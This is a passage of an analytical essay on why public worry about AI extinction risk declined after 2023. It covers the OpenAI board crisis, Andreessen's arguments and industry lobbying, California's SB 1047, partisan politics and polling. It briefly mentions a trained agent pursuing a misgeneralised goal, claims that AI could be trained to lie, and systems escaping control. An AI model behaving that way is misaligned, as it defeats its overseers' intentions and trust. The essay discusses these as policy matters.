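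Sutskever's memo was weaker as evidence against Altman than as evidence of motive. Most of the screenshots came from Murati, and he had not checked her claims with the other people involved. He conceded that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a safety review, which was one of the matters in dispute. He thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. Murati's own testimony supported him when the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI heard it in 2026. She said Altman told different people opposite things and created "chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman replied that there had been misunderstandings and that "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The trial did not settle who was right. The jury found that Musk had sued too late,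 and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Still, the firing had some connection to safety. The directors' job was to make a company that was trying to build AGI put its mission first, and they needed reliable information from its chief executive to do that. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

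Sutskever also confirmed the remark behind the staff letter. When executives told the board that destroying OpenAI would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. Sutskever also recalled that the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders within a day or two of the firing, about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge. He remembered the other directors being more favourable to the idea than he was, Toner most of all. Marketing AI Institute quotes Toner denying that she arranged the call or that the others supported a merger. Someone who knew only about the remark and the call could reasonably have suspected an ideological takeover.

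### Whether the backlash reached the public

A mistaken story can discredit people as effectively as a true one, and this one had time to spread before Toner gave her account. By the time she began to speak publicly in December 2023, she had acquired what Robison (2023) called a "less-than-flattering rap online". She did not describe the board's reasons in detail until May 2024, after the review had ended.

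The timing of the polls suggests that the crisis may have reduced concern about AI risk. YouGov's November 2023 poll took place on the day of the staff letter, and its next poll found less concern about extinction, though chance could account for most of that drop. The more favourable view of AI that Gallup recorded in 2024 is harder to connect with the crisis, since a bitter fight among an AI company's leaders is not an obvious reason to think better of AI. If the crisis had made a deep impression on the public, it might also have changed people's trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, but that trust barely moved.

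Most people probably never learned who the directors were. During jury selection for Musk's lawsuit in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026, fewer candidates knew who Altman was than knew who Musk was, even if they were familiar with ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). If some people in OpenAI's home region didn't know Altman after more than two years of further publicity, Toner and McCauley are unlikely to have been widely known elsewhere. The crisis could still have affected the public indirectly, by making journalists and politicians less willing to repeat the warnings, but no poll isolates this effect.

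People in policy circles drew opposite lessons from the crisis. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told GZERO Media in *Like asking the butcher how to test his meat* that it made it "crystal clear" that companies alone should not govern powerful AI. Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) reported that Toner and McCauley made a similar case, calling for governments to regulate AI companies. The failure of OpenAI's self-governance supports the case for outside rules, but only for those who don't blame that failure on the people now asking for the rules.

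Suspicion of effective altruists lasted within the industry. At Sutskever's deposition, almost two years after the firing, a lawyer for OpenAI asked him about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy. She then asked whether Holden Karnofsky, who had also been associated with it, was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, and whether Daniela was related to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Sutskever's lawyer objected that the questions were a waste of time.

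## The view that the AI industry outspent and outargued its critics

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after the board crisis. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* took his departure as a sign that the fight over AI was finished. He had been the company's last influential leader known to question Altman's push to release AI quickly. According to the article, every competitor now shared Altman's approach and accelerationists controlled much of the industry's money, while people worried about AI kept only "some footholds in Washington".

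Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter, went further that month. According to the institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*, he accused big technology companies of diverting attention from existential risk to stave off meaningful regulation, and compared their lobbying to the tobacco industry's. In January 2025, a TechCrunch review of the year similarly argued that Silicon Valley had stifled the AI doom movement with a vision of prosperity from generative AI that also suited its finances.

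On this view, the warnings faded because companies and investors with a lot to lose from a slowdown had more money and a more optimistic story than their critics, and whether the warnings were true made little difference.

### Andreessen's case for building faster

Marc Andreessen wrote the fullest version of that story in an essay published in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), told a California senator that it had over $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI companies (a16z, 2024).

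Andreessen (2023) argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that human intelligence has given us medicine, science and a vastly higher standard of living, so a technology that adds to it should improve almost everything. He wrote that every child could have a tutor with infinite patience, and every scientist an assistant. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote in his manifesto that October, in a passage Fortune (2023) quoted, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) objected that he ignored or belittled evidence of the harm technologies do.

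Delaying AI would lead to some preventable deaths, but a small reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh them. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a six-month delay would result in 3 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so by this rough estimate the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points. Someone could doubt that a pause would reduce the risk that much, but Andreessen did not need to argue this because he thought there was no such risk.

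His reason was that AI is not alive. He argued that it has no goals and will no more come to life than a toaster will, so the idea that it might decide to kill people is a "category error". This misses the researchers' argument. The agent that ran to the old spot instead of the coin did so without being alive. Andreessen had a stronger point when he asked what would falsify the warnings and how anyone would know that danger was near. In 2023 the people giving the warnings had no agreed answer.

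Andreessen also called AI risk a cult. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, complained in his notes on the essay that Andreessen had promised to weigh the arguments on their merits but then resorted to name-calling.

The essay's most influential idea may have been its account of who benefits from regulation, which Andreessen borrowed from a story economists tell about Prohibition. Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, while bootleggers wanted the ban because they could profit from it, and the bootleggers did better. In his version, the Baptists are people who really believe AI could kill everyone. The bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that only large companies can afford to follow, leaving a government-protected cartel, an outcome known as regulatory capture. He also counted researchers and campaigners who earn a living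 from warning about AI as probable bootleggers.

In the summer of 2023, it was reasonable to suspect that AI companies supported regulation out of self-interest. Altman had just asked the US Senate to require licences for the most powerful models, and a company with hundreds of lawyers can get a licence more easily than a small one. But the same suspicion applies to a man whose firm profits if AI companies grow without restriction.

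Andreessen wanted large companies and startups to build AI as fast as they could, with no barriers to open-source AI, which anyone can download and change. He conceded that criminals would misuse it, but argued that hacking and bioterrorism were already crimes and that defenders could use AI too. He thought the greatest risk was that China would achieve global dominance in AI and use it for authoritarian control. This fear is in some tension with his support for open-source AI, because anyone in China can download an open American model. He would presumably answer that the country with the most developers building on its models stays ahead.

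### Executives and extinction

Some critics on the left also think that AI executives promote fear of extinction for their own benefit. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* contrasts AI companies, which it says play up existential risk, with tobacco companies, which answered warnings by asking for more research. Tegmark, however, likened AI companies to the tobacco industry for playing down the risk.

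Altman's statements fit both accounts at different times. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He signed the extinction statement in 2023. Shortly before the board fired him that November, he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction, and the only downside it named was disruption to jobs. A month later Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who was still worried, published about 14,000 words on how good a world with AI could be, partly because he had a reputation as a doomer.

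The heads of the largest technology companies had fewer warnings about AI to retract. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos called it overhyped in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving soon. If fear of extinction helped sales, these men would probably have promoted it.

It's hard to tell whether Altman changed his mind or was adapting his message to a different audience. By 2024 he had investors, customers and regulators to reassure, and he no longer needed a dramatic mission to get noticed. Either way, journalists lost an unusually good story, because a chief executive's warning that his own product may end the world is more newsworthy than the usual promise of benefits such as curing diseases.

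### What the lobbying figures measure

Lobbying on AI grew quickly, though most of the new lobbyists did not work for AI companies. The consumer group Public Citizen searched federal disclosures and counted more than 3,400 lobbyists working on AI-related issues in 2023, up 120% from 2022. About 80% came from outside the technology industry, from sectors such as finance, health care and defence. Technology companies made up only 16% of the clients, according to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*. *AI Lobby Expands* cites data from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics, showing that over 550 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2024, compared with 460 in all of 2023.

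The leading AI developers still spent little on federal lobbying. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000.

These figures are poor evidence that industry spending reduced discussion of extinction. A hospital group that lobbies on AI probably cares about rules for medical software. The OpenSecrets count includes think tanks as well as companies, and neither count separates lobbying for stricter rules from lobbying against them. Companies also hire lobbyists when politicians are alarmed, so the 2023 jump in lobbying could as easily have resulted from the attention to AI risk as caused that attention to fade. Showing that the industry outspent its critics would also require adding up what the critics spent.

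More open political spending came too late to explain why attention to AI risk faded in 2024. By April 2026, super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump were attacking the AI safety community as "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Future of Life Institute was by then planning to spend $100,000 a month on online videos and other content about AI safety.

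### SB 1047

The two sides fought most directly over SB 1047, a California bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. The bill aimed to stop people using the largest AI models to cause "critical harms", such as cyberattacks or the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). It would have applied to any developer doing business in California whose model was large enough.

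The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, protect their models from theft, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut down any copy they controlled. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that developers would also have had to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

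LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five rounds of amendments between early June and late August. A June amendment limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The August amendments, several of which Anthropic had proposed, changed much of the rest of the bill.

| | July 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) and over $100 million to train | The same |
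| Modified versions of covered models | At least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of further training, at any cost | The further training must also cost at least $10 million |
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" |
| False safety statements | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | A board within an existing agency |

The investors' main objection was that the bill would hurt startups. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, argued that a fixed compute threshold would soon catch small companies, because better algorithms would let models match today's largest ones with far less computation. But better algorithms would have let more models escape the bill, by bringing the computation they needed below the threshold. Cheaper chips would push more models over the threshold, and the $100 million minimum was meant to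 protect small developers from that. Midha did fairly complain that nobody had settled whether costs such as researchers' salaries, data and abandoned training runs counted towards the minimum.

In its August letter to Wiener, a16z pointed out that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, up from none 16 months earlier. But the bill applied that threshold to further training of a covered model, and the three models had used that much in their entire training. The threshold for a new model was more than three times as high. The firm made a better point about small companies that adapt other people's models, since the July version could cover them however little they spent. The $10 million minimum in the final version largely fixed this problem.

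### Whether founders could go to jail

The claim that startup founders could go to jail for building AI spread widely. In its introduction to Midha's interview, a16z warned that misrepresenting a model's abilities to the new agency "could land a developer in jail for perjury". Midha complained that the bill made developers responsible for what strangers did with their models, then said that no rational founder or academic would risk "jail time or financial ruin" to advance AI.

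On 1 July Wiener called the talk of criminal liability misleading in an open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). The firm replied in August that the bill required developers to sign a statement about their model's risks under penalty of perjury. It accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued that executives would have to swear to guesses about unlikely disasters and might face prosecution for leaving one out.

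Under the perjury clause in the July version of the bill, a founder could have gone to prison for knowingly lying to the state, but not for making an honest mistake or because a criminal misused the founder's model. Legislators removed the clause before their final votes.

### Supporters, opponents and pollsters

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although Andreessen's theory of bootleggers predicts that the largest AI companies would welcome such a bill. Anthropic, after getting many of the changes it wanted, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's political arm.

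The bill's opponents often took their arguments from one another. According to *Lies and deception*, a critical account of a16z's campaign, Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi cited the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several members of Congress when she opposed the bill. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other representatives in a letter that, by this account, contained few arguments of its own. Li had a commercial interest, since a16z had invested in her new company.

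But some opponents had no company to protect. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes. She represents part of Silicon Valley and so had some interest in the industry's success, but people who study AI's present harms had long made the same complaint.

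In March 2024, two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had made the more basic argument that safety is not a property of a model, though they did not aim it at SB 1047. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to scam victims, so they argued that the model's developer is the wrong party to hold responsible for preventing misuse. This is a serious objection to a law about misuse. It is a weaker objection to a law about models acting badly on their own, because that danger depends much more on how the developer trained the model.

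The results of polls on SB 1047 depended mainly on their wording. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and create liability for catastrophic harm, and between 59% and 70% supported it in three polls. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told them that it would create a new agency, expose small startups to fines of tens of millions of dollars and perhaps drive jobs out of the state. It found 28% in favour and 46% against. Few respondents can have known much about the bill before pollsters described it.

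### The vote and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. After the August amendments, the Assembly approved it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

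Newsom's stated reasons differed somewhat from those of the investors, who had complained that the bill would cover too many developers. In Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered too few models. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for not accounting for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He shared the investors' worry about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public, and earlier that month he had told a technology conference that the bill might have a chilling effect on open-source developers.

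In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that this reasoning was backwards. He said that if companies develop dangerous systems without precautions, rules about how people may use them will come too late, because nobody can enforce those rules on the users or the systems.

The veto was a victory for the industry, but it is weak evidence that the industry had won the argument. Legislators heard the objections from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Pelosi and passed the bill anyway, by a wide margin. They had not forgotten about extinction either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, opened with a passage from the right-to-warn letter about "human extinction". News outlets across the country covered the bill. Its sponsors consoled themselves that it had brought AI safety to the front of a national movement,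 according to Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

Wiener himself talked about more familiar dangers than a machine that escapes control. He told KQED that the bill was about people using AI to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon, and that this was "not science fiction at all". These risks are catastrophic but not existential, and he evidently found them easier to defend when trying to win votes in 2024. The accusation of science fiction, which Midha had also made, may have changed how supporters talked even where it did not change how legislators voted.

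The timing is also a problem for the industry explanation. Most of the fall in public concern had already happened by mid-March 2024, when few people outside California politics had heard of SB 1047. Andreessen's essays and the first surge in lobbying came early enough to have contributed, but no poll connects them to the fall. They could more easily have influenced politicians and technology workers, who were more likely than the general public to read the essays or meet the lobbyists.

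Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longstanding critic of AI alarm, thinks the people warning about AI did most of the damage to their own cause. In her Techdirt article *2024*, she argued that they had gone too far in 2023 and provoked a backlash, and cited SB 1047 as a cautionary tale. The California legislature's votes on the bill fit her explanation as poorly as they fit Tegmark's.

In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers, but it omits SB 1047's requirements that developers undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down.

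## The view that the US presidential campaign made AI safety a partisan matter

The fight over SB 1047 did not follow party lines, since Democrats were on both sides. Wiener wrote the bill, Pelosi and Lofgren opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it. The national parties, however, were moving apart on AI. In July 2024 the Republicans promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and in August the Democrats promised to build on his policies.

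On this view, the warnings faded because people came to associate them with one party. Politicians gain little by raising a danger that the other party has made its cause, and their voters hear people they trust dismiss it.

### The parties in 2023

Early in the surge, Republican voters were at least as worried as Democrats. In May 2023, 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters and 60% of Joe Biden's agreed that AI could threaten humankind, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023). In August, 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). YouGov's large poll in April 2023 also showed no obvious difference between the parties in fear of extinction.

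Congress worked across party lines too. In September 2023 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that an independent body license the most powerful models. At a Senate forum that December, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, asked whether AI could surpass the smartest humans or help someone create a deadly new pathogen. The Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024) quotes him alongside the Democratic congressman Don Beyer, who said he could not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity.

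In *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that Biden claimed too much power over AI in his order of October 2023, and that doing so "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing bipartisan momentum in Congress. Thierer generally opposes heavy regulation, so he had reason to dislike the order anyway. He is right that it gave Republicans a Biden policy to oppose. But the momentum did not stop at once. In April 2024 two Republican senators, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, joined a Democrat and an independent to propose federal oversight of extreme risks from AI, such as its use in making biological weapons.

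### What Republicans promised

Trump was campaigning against the order within weeks. At a rally in late 2023, he promised to repeal it and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech (Defense One, 2024).

The Republican Party (2024) made the repeal official policy in its platform of 8 July 2024. The platform has two sentences on AI, placed between promises on cryptocurrency and space. In the first, Republicans promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order", which they accuse of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". In the second, they support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". They do not say whether AI itself might be dangerous.

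Nobody explained what "human flourishing" meant in the Republican Party's approach to AI. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for binding safety laws, complained in *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024) that Trump had given one of the longest acceptance speeches in history without clarifying the phrase. The group suggested that it might come from the Vatican or from Chicago-school economics, which would lead to very different policies.

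Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, said Trump wrote the passage himself, according to The New York Review of Books. Horowitz and Andreessen both backed Trump that July. The article presents their support as a transaction, since their firm held AI funds worth billions and they described themselves as the world's biggest investors in cryptocurrency, which the platform also favoured. This account is probably too simple, because Horowitz said in October that he would also give money to support Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. But the endorsements brought two of the best-known opponents of AI regulation into Trump's camp as his party was writing its policy.

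Unlike Andreessen, who thinks the danger is imaginary, Trump told the two investors that AI was "very scary", but that America had to win because otherwise China would. These beliefs are compatible, but the second makes the first politically useless, because if the only alternative to an American lead is a Chinese one, fear of AI is no reason to slow down.

JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio, had a different reason to discount the warnings. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, days before Trump chose him as his running mate, he said that the heads of large technology companies kept coming to Congress to describe terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation. He worried that rules written under that pressure would help those companies at consumers' expense. This was Andreessen's argument about bootleggers, and it suited a populist because it let Vance treat the warnings as a trick by big business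 without saying whether they were true. His suspicion fitted Altman's 2023 request for licences better than it fitted the largest companies' opposition to SB 1047.

### The complaint about "woke" AI

In February 2024 people discovered that Google's Gemini produced people of colour when asked for pictures of America's founding fathers. Google apologised and suspended the feature, but many conservatives took the episode as proof that technology companies were building their politics into AI. Vance wrote the next month that one of the biggest risks from AI was that partisans would use it to spread left-wing bias, and he recommended open-source AI as the remedy.

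The complaint could damage the case about extinction because people use the word "safety" for two different things. A company's safety staff may try to stop a chatbot from insulting minorities or producing slurs, and may use some of the same techniques to try to stop a future system from escaping control. Andreessen had already connected the two in his June 2023 essay, where he warned that people who had policed speech on social media would now do the same to AI. A conservative who accepted this could associate "AI safety" with censorship, and Biden's order would have seemed to confirm the link because it covered discrimination as well as catastrophic risks.

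But people who make this complaint may also fear AI a great deal. Someone who thinks a few companies are secretly shaping what everybody reads has no obvious reason to want those companies left alone.

### What Democrats promised

Harris had made the main Democratic argument about existential risk long before she was a candidate. She gave a speech on AI in London on 1 November 2023, before attending the summit at Bletchley Park. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* describes the trip. In the speech, she acknowledged that AI might endanger humanity's existence, for example through AI-designed biological weapons. She then asked whether AI's harms were not also existential for an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, or a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit fake photographs.

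The strongest point in favor of Harris's argument is that a government can work on biased algorithms and biological weapons at once, and people already harmed by AI have a fair claim on its attention. The argument also gave voters a reason to care about AI that did not depend on speculation. Its weakness is that it changes the meaning of "existential." A harm that ruins one life is not comparable in size to one that ends all of them, and a listener could easily conclude that extinction was just one risk among many. Harris did not dismiss the warnings about extinction, but she made them less distinctive. She and Vance took opposite positions on regulation, but both moved the conversation away from loss of control.

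The Democratic platform was similarly broad. Democrats promised to fight algorithmic discrimination, ban voice impersonations and give workers a say in how employers use AI, according to Miller and Iyer (2024), in *US Election*. They also promised to fund the government's AI Safety Institute to develop ways of "evaluating dangerous capabilities", in a passage quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Broadband, CHIPS Act, Green Energy, Other Tech Issues in Democratic Platform* (2024).

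The Center for AI Policy liked the rhetoric but complained that almost nothing in the seven paragraphs on AI seemed enforceable, apart from the ban on voice impersonations. It pointed out that nobody relies on voluntary guidelines to prevent food poisoning. Even the party that supposedly championed AI safety was proposing few requirements for companies.

Before she became a candidate, Harris rejected what she called the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation, a line that Mintz (2024) quoted in a preview of her likely policies as president. One of her advisers listed the risks as cloned voices, fraud, bias and damage to democracy.

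### How little the campaign was about AI

AI was less important to the campaign than all of this suggests. The Republican platform opens with twenty promises, on subjects from the border to women's sports, and none of them mentions AI. The Democrats finished their 92-page platform before Biden withdrew and edited it so lightly afterward that it still refers to his second term.

Broadband Breakfast's *Harris Accepts Democratic Nomination, Vows Support for Rule of Law* (2024) reported that AI was the only technology issue Harris raised when she accepted the nomination. She promised in a single sentence that America, not China, would win the competition for the twenty-first century. She brought AI up again in her September debate with Trump, also as a race with China. The moderators did not ask about AI in that debate or in the June debate between Trump and Biden.

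Voters did not demand more either. Miller and Iyer thought technology policy was unlikely to bring many people to the polls or change their votes. When Gallup asked voters that September to rate the importance of 22 issues, AI was not on the list.

The campaign is unlikely to have persuaded the public to stop worrying about extinction from AI, since the candidates hardly discussed it. It could have drawn politicians' and journalists' attention away from AI, but a campaign about immigration and inflation would do that to almost any subject without making it partisan.

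### Whether voters divided

Democrats and Republicans were closer together on general questions about AI after the campaign than before it, the opposite of what would be expected if the campaign had divided voters over AI.

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) gives results by party for the question on which Americans' overall answers barely changed between 2023 and 2025. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) and *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) give results by party on how people expect AI to affect society, though the 2023 poll asked about the internet and smartphones in the same question.

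| Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Negative effects on society (YouGov) | June 2023 | 29% | 40% |
| | March 2025 | 41% | 39% |

Between 2023 and 2025, Pew's national figure for concern about AI stayed flat, but concern fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats. Republicans had started out more worried, and by 2025 the two groups were equally concerned. Tech Brew (2025) called this a rare consensus, but it may be less reassuring than it sounds. The shifts are roughly what would happen if each party's voters were following their leaders, and if they continued, Democrats would become more worried than Republicans.

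There is a hint that Democrats and Republicans have diverged since 2023. In a later YouGov survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. That question wasn't specifically about AI, so the comparison with 2023 is loose.

The YouGov figures in the table show a somewhat different pattern, in which Republicans hardly changed and Democrats became more pessimistic. The Democrats' 12-point rise is about three standard errors after allowing for weighting, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although the change in the question may explain part of it. Democrats also had a new reason for pessimism in March 2025, because Trump was in office and several technology billionaires had attended his inauguration. In a Pew Research Center survey that month, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with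 36% of Democrats. I think those numbers would be quite different if Harris were president.

Democratic and Republican voters did differ on AI regulation, but the gap predated the campaign. Surveys in 2023 found Democrats more supportive than Republicans of federal AI regulation, though not of a pause in research. In July 2024, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, according to the poll Miller and Iyer describe, and only 8% of all voters polled wanted less regulation. The Republicans who wrote the platform therefore disagreed with about half of their own voters.

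Polls from around the election show little sign of a partisan split. Gallup (2025) surveyed 3,975 adults in the month after the vote and found that Republicans and Democrats had similar, mostly negative views of what AI would do to jobs, national security and social connections. The University of South Carolina also found that the country's deep polarisation did not significantly affect attitudes to AI.

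The size and timing of the fall in fear of extinction make it even harder to attribute to partisanship. About three in ten Americans in YouGov's samples are Republicans, so their concern would have had to drop by about 23 points to cause the seven-point overall fall between April 2023 and March 2024 on their own. Pew recorded a fall of nine points among Republicans on its broader question, over nearly two years. The platform, Vance's remarks at the hearing and the investors' endorsements all came in July 2024, after the fall in YouGov's polls, and concern about extinction barely changed between March and December of that year. Thierer's version, which starts with Biden's order, fits the dates better, but it describes what happened in Congress, and he offers no evidence that voters noticed.

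### Partisan language in the news

Partisan media could have divided their audiences over AI safety even while the candidates talked about other things. In their companion analysis of six countries, Allaham and colleagues sorted 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets by the outlets' political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. They compared which AI risks the outlets covered between January 2022 and October 2024.

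Right-wing outlets wrote about some AI risks more often than left-wing outlets did. Misuse of AI came up in 43% of right-wing articles and 36% of left-wing ones, and discrimination or toxic content came up in 36% and 25%. Both sides described AI as biased, but they disagreed about whom it harmed. Right-wing outlets wrote about Gemini's images of the founding fathers and about chatbots "skewed against conservatives", while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turn down black applicants and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

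By contrast, the researchers found no politicised language in coverage of AI systems failing or behaving dangerously, the category that includes extinction. Left-wing outlets tended to write about weak systems with crude guardrails, while right-wing outlets were the ones that wrote about AI wiping out humankind or taking control of civilisation. That coverage would be surprising if Republicans had come to see extinction as a left-wing scare.

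The evidence is limited because only about 460 of the articles came from right-wing outlets, and the researchers illustrate the difference over extinction with examples rather than counts. They also combine nearly three years of coverage, which leaves open the possibility that right-wing outlets published most of their extinction stories in 2023 and then lost interest.

### Elon Musk

Elon Musk does not fit the partisan account well. He signed the pause letter in 2023, endorsed Trump in July 2024 and spent more than $250 million to help elect him. Six weeks after the endorsement, he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, which Andreessen, Horowitz and Pelosi opposed.

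Musk also linked complaints about "woke" AI, which were supposed to turn conservatives away from AI safety, to existential risk. He had argued since 2022 that training AI to be "woke" meant training it to lie, and that this could be deadly. For him, political bias was a cause of existential risk, so he didn't have to choose between the two concerns. He is hardly a typical Republican, and he had a competing AI company to promote. But he was Trump's largest donor, and he supported a safety bill during the campaign without visibly hurting his standing with Trump.

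### After the election

The division among politicians outlasted the campaign, though it never followed party lines exactly. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office and in July 2025 signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Vance told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That October David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators, a complaint Vance had made in 2024 without naming a company. Among Democrats, Senator Chris Murphy warned in November that AI would "destroy us" unless regulating it became a national priority.

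Other Republicans opposed the White House on AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. In September Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 licensing plan had stalled, introduced a bill to make developers submit their most advanced systems for federal testing, including for the risk that people would lose control of them. Among voters, Democrats were following AI a little more closely than Republicans by the summer of 2026, when 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that they had heard at least a moderate amount about it.

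## The view that AI came to look ordinary, limited and overhyped

People's own experience of using AI may have mattered more than the parties and the lobbyists. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, suggested that doomsday predictions "may have become less compelling" to the public once the shock of ChatGPT wore off and bots in 2024 were still recommending glue for pizza.

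People could have come to see AI this way for several reasons. They may have got used to talking to a machine. They may have seen AI make silly mistakes and decided it was too stupid to be dangerous. Or they may have heard that disaster was coming, noticed that it hadn't come, and stopped listening. All three explanations could be true, but only the last depends on what the people giving the warnings had predicted.

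### Getting used to chatbots

Grady and Castro (2023) predicted that attention to AI risk would fade. ITIF, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, published their report, *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, on 1 May 2023, the day Hinton announced that he had left Google. They described a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which fear of a new technology rises, peaks, and then declines as people become familiar with it and see its benefits. They added that the media also slowly lose interest but rarely correct the record. Critics once feared that record albums would make live shows redundant and that radio would destroy the record industry, and neither happened. They advised policymakers to hold off on new laws aimed at generative AI until the hysteria passed.

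They deserve some credit, because concern about extinction did fall over the following year. But they chose examples in which the critics turned out to be wrong. A fall in fear is also poor evidence that the fear was exaggerated, because people get used to dangerous things too. Most new drivers, for example, stop being nervous long before they become safe.

The polls give the habituation theory mixed support. If familiarity calmed people, those who used AI most should have worried least, but in YouGov's April 2023 poll frequent users were much more concerned about extinction than people who never used it. Frequent users may still have started out even more worried and then calmed down. A pollster would have to question the same people repeatedly to find out.

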